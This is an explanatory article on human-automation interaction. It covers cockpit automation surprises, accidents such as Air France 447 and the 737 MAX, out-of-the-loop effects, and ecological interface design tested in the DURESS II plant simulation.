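But a better chart might not have been enough. Lee and Seppelt note that the crew also failed to heed signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water. They trusted the chart more than what they could see from the ship. The move away from paper may have removed another check. When mariners plot positions on paper charts, they can check one another's work and discuss anything they are unsure of. An automatically updated position gives them fewer chances to do this.

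### When hindsight makes a clue look obvious

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know the outcome of an event to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how a historical conflict ended judged that ending more likely than did people who had not. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their judgement. Accident investigators have the same difficulty because they know which of hundreds of readings turned out to matter.

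Tests after the Roselawn crash showed that ice on the cockpit's side windows could be a sign of freezing drizzle, which can leave ice behind the wing's protected area. The NTSB pointed out that the pilots could not have been expected to recognize this sign, because pilots of that type of aircraft did not yet know about it. Later reports also showed that ice could form behind the protected area without appearing on the side windows.

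The flight recorder also showed two small increases in drag, about 24 minutes and 6 minutes before the loss of control. The NTSB thought ice had probably caused both. A drag display might have helped the pilots suspect ice, but small changes can have other causes, and nobody can tell from one accident's recording how often they would have appeared on safe flights. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether the display would have been a useful warning or another distraction.

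The CSB examined computer records of the 19 startups before the Texas City explosion and found that the liquid level in the tower had passed the high-level alarm 65 times. The alarm had been active for more than 50 hours, and in 15 of the startups the liquid rose beyond the transmitter's range. In startup after startup, operators had seen this alarm without a disaster, though it looks like a clear warning in hindsight. They deliberately kept the level high because a low level could shut down the furnace.

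BP could have used those records to test a new display before installing it. Engineers could have calculated the material balance for each startup and checked how often it showed a large surplus. If a large surplus appeared only when the tower was dangerously full, they could have used it as an alarm. If it appeared in most startups, operators would soon have become as used to the new alarm as they were to the old one, but managers would have learned from the records that operators often did not know how much liquid was in the tower.

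## What do automation surprises show?

The operator at Texas City misunderstood the process, but operators can also misunderstand the automation that controls it. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something the crew expected. Many surprises involve modes, the settings that determine what the automation is controlling and how it responds to a command. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the automation will do next.

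Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in computerised cockpits, summed up their most common questions about the automation as what it is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays. They may notice that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started descending, or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they have less time to correct the problem.

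### What pilots did not know about the flight computer

An airliner's flight management system can follow a planned route and height profile with little help. Pilots type the plan into a keyboard unit, and for quick changes they dial a heading, speed or altitude into a separate panel. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) reported three studies of how pilots used this system on the Boeing 737-300.

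They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, those who had a surprise to report may be over-represented.

Pilots who had flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit were much less likely to admit to gaps in their understanding (11%, against 54% of the others). They were also less likely to report surprises, but the difference was smaller (42% against 72%). This may mean that surprises persist after pilots have learned how the system works, or that experienced pilots overestimate what they know. The 11% represents only two of the 19 pilots with this experience.

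The questionnaire also asked for examples. More than 60 concerned the modes that control climb and descent, and 28 concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the crew started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path.

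In the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 in 15 simulator sessions. They mastered the basic operations within the first few sessions. Later, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. Some pilots could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal take-off but could not apply this to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not use when it is needed.

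In the third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience with the system, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around the problems they had found earlier and questioned the pilots during quiet periods.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The serious gaps appeared in three unusual situations where a pilot would have little time:

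- **Aborting a take-off at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect them. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out when they described what they would do.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid another aircraft.** There were three ways to do this. Three pilots knew all of them and seven knew none. Another seven suggested at least one method that worked and at least one that did not.
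- **Losing the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway.** The indicator disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at it. About half knew what the aircraft would do next.

Line pilots rarely meet these situations, so they can fly for years without discovering the gaps in their knowledge. One told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." However, the pilots only described the first two responses. In a real aborted take-off, some might have felt the levers move and held them back. The study also had no comparison group with a different display, so it cannot show how many of the gaps a better display would have closed.

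### Why the automation surprises people

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the operator's mental model of it has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Suppose a pilot of a 737-300 sets the autopilot to climb at a fixed rate. If the climb is too steep to keep a safe airspeed, the autopilot switches to another mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. A pilot who knows this rule can expect the switch and check for it, but one who doesn't has to notice a short label changing on the display with no reason to look there.

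More modes make this harder, because the same action can have different results. Sarter and Woods described three ways to enter a mode called "open descent" on the Airbus A320, in which the engines go to idle and altitude limits in the flight plan do not apply. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Making the same selection a little earlier would not have changed the mode. They thought the crew of an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, in 1990 had probably entered open descent this way unintentionally. The crew discovered the problem only about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

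Designers have tried to make mode changes conspicuous, for instance by briefly drawing a green box around the new label. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted Boeing researchers who counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner and reported that pilots missed 30–40% of the highlighted changes. Many of these misses were probably harmless, since a pilot who correctly expects a change loses little by not reading the label. The same researchers found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode took its altitude targets from the flight plan, a mistake that more conspicuous labels would not correct.

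In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) also examined whether newer aircraft had solved the problem. They collected surprises from A320 pilots and then ran a full-mission simulation, in which crews fly a complete trip with its normal workload. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggested that this was because the A320's systems act more independently and are more closely linked, so one input can have effects elsewhere.

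### Separating display faults from gaps in knowledge

An operator can be surprised because the display hides something or because the operator lacks the knowledge to interpret it. One way to tell these apart is to stop a simulation and ask the operator how the automation works. If the operator answers correctly but missed what happened, the fault probably lies in the display or in the operator's attention. If the operator answers incorrectly, a clearer display of the current mode may not be enough.

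Pilots had trouble with the aborted take-off mainly because they lacked knowledge. Thirteen of the 20 did not understand how the throttles behaved. Three more had inert knowledge, meaning they knew the missing step but remembered it only when asked about it directly. Four gave the right response unprompted, though one of them did not know the reason for it. More training would probably help the thirteen. The three with inert knowledge needed practice at recalling the step during an aborted take-off, or a cue at the right moment.

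The missing glideslope was primarily a display problem. The designers signalled a fault by removing the glideslope indication, and pilots were slow to notice that it was gone. A visible warning would have addressed the delay, but the pilots who did not know what the aircraft would do next would still have needed training.

Some designs can mislead even a pilot who understands them perfectly. In one cockpit, pilots used the same window to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle. The two values looked almost alike, and the pilot had to check a separate label to know which one the automation would use. Pilots can be trained to check the label, but showing each value in a different format would remove the need.

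A poor display and a pilot's poor mental model of the automation can also make each other worse. If the display does not show why the aircraft changed its behaviour, the pilot learns little from the surprise and may be surprised in the same way again. A pilot with a poor model does not know which indication to look at or when.

Woods and Sarter reported that airline training managers taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. One manager complained that manufacturers were building a system that took more time to learn than airlines had for training. Removing modes would reduce what pilots have to learn and what the display has to show, but manufacturers keep some modes because different airlines want them.

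### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The accident began with an obvious change in the automation, unlike the quiet mode changes in the studies above, but the crew still did not understand what had happened.

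The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings unreliable. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode called alternate law. In this mode, the computers no longer prevented the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft, as they do in normal law.

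The crew could see that the autopilot had disconnected and that the control law had changed, and one pilot read out part of the message about the loss of protections. But no message showed that the computers had detected a disagreement between the airspeed readings, which had caused these changes. The crew had to work this out from its effects while one of them took manual control at high altitude, where large stick movements can quickly cause trouble.

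The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. During this time, the crew had misleading guidance from the flight director, a pair of bars on the attitude display that shows the pilot how to pitch and bank to follow the selected mode. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes showed that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe that their actions were right, but it could not establish that the pilot was following the bars.

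A stall warning sounded briefly and then continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy was to lower the nose. The aircraft did not display that angle, so the pilots could not check the warning against it. The BEA noted that the crew could have mistaken signs of the stall for signs of excess speed.

As the stall deepened, the warning became contradictory because of its design. Its computers treated measurements of the wing's angle as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. This happened at about the time the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was the correct action,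 but it appeared to cause the stall to someone who did not know about the 60-knot limit.

The airspeed was wrong for only 29 seconds on the captain's display and 54 seconds on the standby instrument. The aircraft crashed just under four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Airbus had anticipated this abnormal condition and had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the crew never identified the event that called for it and did not use it. The pilots had not trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The BEA also criticised the cockpit indications, and recommended changes to training, the flight director and the conditions in which the stall warning operates. It asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the airflow.

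The BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings. The crews kept control, although many did not follow the procedure exactly. So the displays did not make a crash inevitable. But airlines and manufacturers could easily have taken those safe outcomes as evidence that crews understood the failure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilot manuals for the 737 MAX did not explain the function that moved the aircraft's nose down in two accidents. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

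Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. In both accidents the sensor gave a false high reading, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. He could see the trim wheels turning beside him, but nobody had told him about software that would turn them again a few seconds after he stopped correcting.

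The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted trim without simulating the alerts that a failed sensor would also cause. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and cut off power to the trim motor. This was part of a general procedure for uncontrolled trim, and it worked without the crew needing to know about MCAS. Boeing and regulators had reminded pilots of the procedure by the time of the Ethiopian flight. That crew cut off the power but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed, so knowing more about the software would not have solved all their problems.

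### Being out of the loop

Operators may struggle to take over from automation even when it is simple and they understand it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley call people "out of the loop" when they monitor a process, watch for a critical event, or accept or reject a computer's actions instead of controlling the process themselves.

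In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people made navigation decisions alone or with different amounts of help from an expert system, up to full automation. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide. Before the failure, they knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others but understood less well what those facts meant.

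That result is closely related to Bainbridge's concern because it distinguishes reading a display from understanding it. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. But their experiment varied how much people had to do, not how easy the display was to read, so a clear display might not have the same effect on someone who still makes the decisions.

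Endsley and Kaber later divided the work more finely in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which either they or the computer monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out. While the automation worked, it helped most when it carried out the chosen option. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

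In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether this pattern was general. They ranked automation by its degree, which rises as a computer does more of the work and moves from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but tended to worsen performance after a failure. This harm was most likely when automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. This fits the icing study, where wrong information did the most harm when the display gave pilots a command.

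Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the pattern applies to real control rooms. Most of the evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks, often performed by people who had only recently learned them. In a 2020 study of licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the predicted trade-off. Licensed operators work in teams, know the plant well and have alarms and procedures to help them, any of which might protect them when automation fails.

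Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. A fair test needs automation that gives a clear benefit in normal operation and then fails in a way that makes operators do the same work themselves. Without both, failing to find a trade-off is weak evidence against the theory. Realistic simulator studies also tend to have few crews, so they can miss a moderate effect. The laboratory results are good evidence that taking people out of decisions can weaken their response to a failure, but they are not a sound basis for predicting how large the effect will be in a particular control room.

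### How common surprises are

Accidents and simulator tests show how automation surprises happen but are a poor guide to how often they occur. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year. The typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

In about 90% of the surprises in the survey, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which analysed the same survey, estimated that a pilot experiences an event serious enough to report about once every three years.

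The survey's main purpose was to compare two explanations of automation surprises. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that they interpret what they see in light of their existing understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The paper favours the second explanation, partly because 59% of pilots said their trust had not changed after their last surprise and 89% had noticed the surprise themselves.

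The evidence for that choice is weaker than it looks. The survey asked about surprises that pilots remembered, so it would find many that they had noticed themselves and could not count those that nobody noticed. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of events. The paper counts this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are very reliable, but some of the malfunctions may have been real. The paper also plays down excessive trust as 12% of all the reasons given, but pilots could give several reasons, and the same 38 answers amount to 21% of the 180 events.

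Surprises are more prominent in accident records. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems helped cause 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. BEA's *Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* followed a series of accidents and serious incidents during go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. It listed surprise and difficulty managing the automatic systems among the features these events seemed to share.

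These figures are compatible with the Dutch survey, because accident investigators start with flights that went badly, while the survey covered ordinary flying. After a surprise in cruise, the crew usually have time to switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand. During a go-around, the aircraft is close to the ground and the crew have to change its thrust, pitch and flight path within seconds.

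## How can a display show how a process works?

A designer cannot prepare a warning for a fault that nobody has thought of, but knows how the readings should relate to each other when the plant is working normally and can show that relationship on the screen. This is the idea behind ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992. They took the word "ecological" from a school of psychology that studies perception in the environments where people and animals use it.

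### Faults as broken relations

If a pump is running and the valve after it is open, water should flow. If more water enters a tank than leaves it, the level should rise. Vicente and Rasmussen call such relations constraints. They come from the laws of physics, the way the plant is built and its purpose. A plant is working normally when all its constraints hold, so a fault must break at least one of them. An operator who can see whether they all hold may notice a fault that the designers did not anticipate.

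To show how a process works, a display has to include every variable in a relation. A rising level means little to an operator who cannot see the flows. Nobody knows in advance which relation will break, so the designer has to show all the relations that matter to the plant's goals.

Vicente and Rasmussen developed the method on a microworld, a small simulation for experiments. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente describe the later version, DURESS II, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*. Two feedwater streams supply two reservoirs, and the operator has to keep one at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting a changing demand for water from each. The controls are eight valves, two pumps and two heaters.

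Listing every combination of faults is impractical even for this small plant. If each of the 12 components can fail in only one way, there are 12 single faults, 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. But each reservoir has only one mass balance and one energy balance, however many faults are possible. A crack, an open drain and a loose joint all disturb the mass balance in the same way, even if the designer never imagined any of them.

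Mass and energy are conserved even during a fault. If a tank leaks, the designer's equation fails because it has no term for the leak, but the water still exists. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) argued in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that operators can therefore keep using the conservation laws to control the plant when the normal procedures no longer apply.

Engineers had already used the same principle for automatic fault detection, in which a computer compares the readings with a model's predictions and looks for unexplained differences. In ecological interface design, the operator makes that comparison and diagnoses the fault.

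### A leak in the numbers

Let *M* be the mass of water in a reservoir, *F* the flow in and *D* the flow out. The mass balance is:

d*M*/d*t* = *F* − *D*

If 8 kg/s of water flows into a reservoir and 5 kg/s flows out, the contents should grow by 3 kg/s. A reservoir that held 600 kg should hold 780 kg a minute later. If it holds only 720 kg, 1 kg/s is missing, so either water is leaking or a sensor is wrong.

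The energy balance can narrow this down. Let *T* be the temperature of the reservoir, *T*₀ the temperature of the feedwater, *Q* the heater's output and *c* the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.2 kJ. The energy stored in the water, counted from 0 °C, is *E* = *cMT*, and it changes like this:

d*E*/d*t* = *cFT*₀ + *Q* − *cDT*

Suppose the feedwater arrives at 10 °C and the reservoir is at 40 °C. The inflow brings in 336 kW and the outflow carries away 840 kW. A heater running at 1,008 kW warms the 8 kg/s inflow by 30 °C. The reservoir then gains 504 kW, which equals the energy in an extra 3 kg/s of water at 40 °C, so the temperature stays constant.

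A leak removes both water and the heat in it, so the reservoir's temperature doesn't change. But if the inflow meter reads 8 kg/s when the true flow is 7 kg/s, the heater is warming less water than the operator thinks, and the reservoir gets hotter.

| Cause | Growth the operator sees | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3 kg/s | Steady |
| Leak of 1 kg/s | 2 kg/s | Steady |
| Outflow meter reads 1 kg/s too low | 2 kg/s | Steady |
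| Level sensor understates the rise | 2 kg/s | Steady |
| Inflow meter reads 1 kg/s too high | 2 kg/s | Rises, at first by about 3 °C a minute |

So the second balance identifies one of the four faults, but the other three still look the same. The leak and the faulty outflow meter are especially hard to tell apart, because in both cases more water is leaving than the meter shows. The operator would need another meter downstream, or a colleague to check the tank. An automatic temperature controller would make the faulty inflow meter harder to detect. It would hold the reservoir at 40 °C by cutting the heater to 882 kW, so the heater's output would be the only clue.

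### Faults that break no displayed relation

The claim that every fault breaks a relation is nearly true by definition, because in this argument normal operation means the state in which the relations hold. The designer still has to decide which relations to show. That list is much shorter than a list of faults, and a good part of it comes from physics, but it can also have gaps, and some faults will not show up on the display.

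Corrosion can thin the wall of a reservoir for years while both balances hold. The water can become contaminated without any change in its mass or temperature. A standby pump can fail while it is switched off, and because its display correctly shows no flow, the fault stays hidden until somebody tries to start the pump.

Two faults can also cancel each other out. If the true inflow is 9 kg/s, the meter reads 8 kg/s, and the reservoir is leaking 1 kg/s, the contents grow by 3 kg/s, which is what the operator would expect from the display.

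Calculated readings can mislead operators in a less obvious way. Vicente and Rasmussen note that existing sensors cannot measure some of the variables a designer might want to show, and that analysis can sometimes supply the missing values. Suppose a reservoir has no level sensor and the computer estimates its contents by adding the inflow and subtracting the outflow. The estimate will always agree with the measured flows, whatever the reservoir actually holds, so comparing them cannot reveal a leak. Operators can use the relation between readings to check for faults only if the readings are independent.

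Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged two other limits. The method works only as far as the designers understand the plant, and sensors are noisy, so the readings never agree exactly even when nothing is wrong. They thought experiments were needed to find out how well operators would cope with that noise.

Their earlier paper illustrates the first limit with the example of tying a shoe by remote control, using robot arms and 15 meters that show the position of each arm, each lace and the shoe. If a lace snaps, the most useful reading would be its tension, but the designer never thought tension mattered and did not include a meter for it.

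An incomplete display can do more harm than no display. In Smith's study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete diagram of a problem did worse than those given no diagram, because they treated it as the whole problem. Operators may likewise assume that a display meant to show how a process works is complete.

### Drawing a relation so that people can see it

An operator could check the mass balance by subtracting one number from another and timing the level with a watch. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted to spare operators this work. They borrowed a distinction that the psychologist Sverker Runeson made between two kinds of instrument. To find the area of a triangle with a ruler, a person has to know the formula and calculate the answer. A polar planimeter gives the area directly when a person traces around the shape. Most control rooms had one indicator for each sensor,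 so operators had to calculate other quantities themselves, as they would with a ruler.

The graphical equivalent of the planimeter relies on emergent features, such as the alignment of a row of needles. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente give the example of an octagon whose corners lie on eight spokes, one for each reading. The designer scales the spokes so that normal values have equal lengths, which makes the octagon regular when the plant is running normally. An abnormal reading moves its corner in or out, and the operator sees a lopsided shape before reading any number.

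Vicente and Rasmussen's second requirement is that the visual feature correspond to a relation that governs the process, because an emergent feature may not be meaningful. If the plant runs at a lower output, several readings may change as they should, and the octagon will lose its regular shape. All eight might instead fall by the same proportion, leaving a smaller octagon that is still regular.

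Vicente and Rasmussen's graphic for the mass balance shows the inflow as a bar across the top and the outflow as a bar across the bottom, with the water level moving up and down between them. A line joins the ends of the two bars. When the flows are equal, whether both are 5 kg/s or both are 8, the line is vertical and the level should stay still. With 8 kg/s in and 5 out, the top is wider than the bottom and the line leans. They compare the figure to a funnel, which fills up when more goes in at the top than can get out at the bottom. The two bars must have the same scale, since otherwise equal flows would produce a sloping line.

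The leak shows up as a mismatch between the line and the level. If the line is vertical and the level is falling, the operator can see without arithmetic that something is wrong. The mismatch is harder to see in the earlier example, because the line leans the right way for a rising level and the level does rise, but at 2 kg/s instead of 3. If the scale covers 1,000 kg, the level after a minute is too low by 6% of the scale, which is easy to miss unless the operator remembers where it started.

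There are at least two ways to solve this problem. A designer could add a second line for the growth the level sensor records, so that any difference shows as a gap between the two lines. Or an operator who suspects a leak could cut the inflow to 5 kg/s. The line would then be vertical, and a leak of 1 kg/s would show as a falling level.

A third figure connects mass, energy and temperature. A horizontal line runs from the stored energy to a diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale. The amount of water sets the slope of the diagonal. If 200 kg of feedwater at 10 °C enters a reservoir that holds 600 kg at 40 °C, the stored energy rises a little but the diagonal becomes much steeper, so the temperature shown falls to 32.5 °C.

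This figure shows that operators should stabilize the volume of water before adjusting the temperature, because changing the volume affects the temperature but changing the heat does not affect the volume. In a 1986 experiment by Moray and colleagues on a similar system, most people worked this out after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators using their display to learn it sooner.

### From the purpose of the plant to its pipes

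In this method, the designer decides which relations to draw by using Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant in five different ways.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS II |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Water at 40 °C and 20 °C, in the amounts demanded |
| Abstract function | The flow of mass and energy | The mass and energy balance of each reservoir |
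| Generalized function | The standard jobs that produce those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water, with their rates |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Valves, pumps and heaters |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The layout of the pipes and vessels |

Each level gives the reason for the one below it and the means of achieving the one above. For example, the heater is there to heat the water, which adds the energy needed to keep the reservoir at 40 °C. Faults spread from lower levels to higher ones. A cracked vessel stores less water, which upsets both balances and eventually the temperature and the supply.

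The display gives the operator an orderly way to search for a fault, ignoring a large part of the plant at each step. Suppose the temperature of the first reservoir has drifted. If the diagonal in the third figure has moved, the amount of water has changed and the operator should look at the mass balance. If it has not moved, the trouble is in the energy balance. The operator then checks whether the energy coming in or the energy going out has changed and, if it is the energy coming in, whether the feedwater or the heater is responsible.

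Vicente and Rasmussen cite several studies in which researchers could fit the reasoning of electronics troubleshooters, programmers and nuclear operators to a hierarchy of this kind. People tended to start with the function that had failed and narrow their search to the faulty part. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for these particular levels, because a researcher can fit spoken reasoning to many different schemes afterwards.

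The hierarchy also shows connections that can be hard to grasp from a diagram of the pipes. In DURESS II, either feedwater stream can supply either reservoir, so if one stream fails, the other can feed both. But this also means that an operator who opens a valve for one reservoir may unintentionally take water from the other.

Experimenters have compared two interfaces for the simulation. The physical interface (P) is a mimic display, the usual schematic of pipes, pumps and valves. It shows the component settings and the values the operator has to control, such as temperatures. The physical-plus-functional interface (P+F) also shows flow rates, heating rates and the balance graphics, so it covers all five levels.

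If a valve is blocked, the P display shows it as open, and the operator has to work out from the falling level that little or no water is getting through. The P+F display shows the open valve next to a flow of zero. It still helps to wait after a valve's setting changes, because flows in the simulation take several seconds to follow, and during that time the two readings disagree even without a fault.

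P+F therefore differs from P in both what it shows and how it shows it. If people do better with P+F, the reason might be the extra readings, the graphics, or both.

Designers cannot find the upper levels just by asking operators what they want to see. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, a post by one of the method's developers, describes a landing display that shows an aircraft's energy. The idea came from aeronautical engineers, who had found that autopilots were more stable when they used energy as feedback. Most pilots doubted that the display would help, but it clarified the separate roles of the throttle, which changes the total energy, and the stick, which mostly trades height for speed.

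### Quick to use and open to reasoning

Vicente and Rasmussen did not accept the trade-off between speed and understanding that Bainbridge's worry implies. They held that a display should never force operators to reason when looking is enough, and should support their reasoning when they need it. Three design principles follow, one for each of Rasmussen's modes of control.

The first concerns skilled action. Operators should be able to act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a marker along a valve's scale, and small movements should combine into larger ones just as small visual elements combine into larger patterns. Experienced musicians read groups of notes and play them as single movements, and Vicente and Rasmussen hoped that operators could develop a similar skill.

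The second principle, for action by rule, is that each cue on the display should consistently match one governing relation. The pressurizer level reading that misled the operators at Three Mile Island did not follow this principle. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the display should have let operators see directly that the water had reached boiling conditions. They cited an overview display by Leo Beltracchi that plots a nuclear plant's steam cycle by temperature and entropy and shows boiling conditions at a definite place on the chart.

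The third principle, which supports reasoning, is to show the whole abstraction hierarchy on the screen. The operator can then use it as a model to trace the likely effects of an action without holding all the connections in memory.

The case for having operators judge by eye rather than by reasoning rests partly on an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He gave people a problem about size, which some could solve by eye and others had to solve by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got exactly the right answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much. Those who judged by eye were seldom exactly right but never far off. In a control room, a slightly wrong answer is usually better than a small chance of a wildly wrong one, though Vicente and Rasmussen warned against generalising too far from such results.

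The second principle is supposed to reconcile speed with understanding. An operator might follow a simple rule such as "if the line leans, adjust the inflow until it is upright". Most such rules fail outside the conditions in which people learned them, but this one follows from the conservation of mass, so it should work in many situations that neither the operator nor the designer has met. An operator who followed it would appear to have reasoned from first principles.

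This solution is attractive, but it can mislead the operator if the tank leaks. An upright line then no longer means a steady level, and the tank will slowly empty while the operator keeps straightening the line. At that point the operator has to reason instead of following the rule. In a footnote to their 1990 paper, Vicente and Rasmussen allowed that a display that is better for perception might be worse for problem solving. They did not know whether such a conflict exists. If it does, they would rather give up some ease of perception, because operators need the most help when they have to go beyond what the screen shows.

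### Whether the operator learns the process too

This leaves Bainbridge's question about learning unanswered. The display shows the mass balance, so the operator does not have to remember it. An operator could spend years keeping the lines upright and come to understand the process very well, or learn only that the lines should be upright. Either way, the operator's work at the controls would look the same as long as the display worked.

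Heating in DURESS II shows how different these kinds of knowledge are. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente report a rule that two users of the P interface worked out. Once the plant is steady, the first heater's setting should equal the demand on its reservoir, and the second heater's setting should be a third of the demand on its reservoir. The rule fits feedwater at 10 °C, which has to warm by 30 °C for the first reservoir and by 10 °C for the second. If the feedwater warmed to 15 °C, an operator who kept to the rule would end up with reservoirs at 45 °C and 25 °C, while one who knew where the rule came from could correct it at once.

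Vicente and Rasmussen wrote in 1990 that operators would ideally acquire a complete and accurate understanding of the system just by practising with the display. They conceded that in real plants the display would not be enough, especially for faults, and that operators would need training that was not tied to the situations they had already met. In the post on ecological interfaces, the aim is likewise to shape people's mental models rather than match the ones they already have.

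These are intentions, and Bainbridge's doubt applies to them with some force, because the better the graphics work, the less an operator has to think about mass and energy. To settle this, someone would have to test experienced operators without the graphics, asking them what the tank will do with 8 kg/s flowing in and 5 kg/s flowing out, and what they would suspect if it did something else.

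## Do displays of process structure help with unforeseen events?

A structural display may help operators while they are using it, regardless of what they learn from it. Researchers have compared structural displays with mimic displays by testing engineering students in the DURESS simulation and professional operators in simulators of real plants. Most results favour the structural displays. But in a realistic nuclear plant simulation, the advantage appeared only before the first alarm, and only in events that no procedure covered.

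Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, made the first comparison, again using diagnosis and recall, with novices and people with expert knowledge of thermal hydraulics. He concluded that the P+F interface, which adds flows and balance graphics to the mimic diagram, supported reasoning better than the mimic-only P interface because it was closer to an expert's mental model. But the participants did not have to control a plant that was behaving abnormally.

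### A plant that responds at the wrong speed

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente gave P to eight engineering students and P+F to another eight. Each student ran the plant for about 25 hours over 80 trials. In each trial, they had 30 minutes to start up the plant, bring two temperatures and two output flows to their targets, and keep all four there for five minutes.

For most of the first 60 trials, the components responded at fixed speeds. The heaters had a time constant of 15 seconds and everything else had one of 5 seconds, so a valve completed about 63% of a change in 5 seconds. In the last 20 trials, the researchers multiplied all the time constants by a factor that varied unpredictably between 0.1 and 10. At the slow extreme, a heater took 150 seconds to do what it had done in 15. A student who opened a valve, saw little happen and opened it further would end up with far too much water.

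Completion times rose by 24% with P+F and by 43% with P, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. The other measures show where P+F users saved time:

| Change from normal to altered trials | P | P+F |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | +43% | +24% |
| Time to reach all four targets | +99% | +93% |
| Time spent oscillating around the targets | +112% | +58% |
| Largest deviation beyond a target | +51% | −26% |

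Both groups took about twice as long to reach the targets, but P+F users then stabilized the plant sooner. The balance graphics probably helped because they show whether the inflow matches the outflow, and therefore whether the level should stay steady. Students with the mimic display have to wait to see if the level changes, which takes longer when every component is slow.

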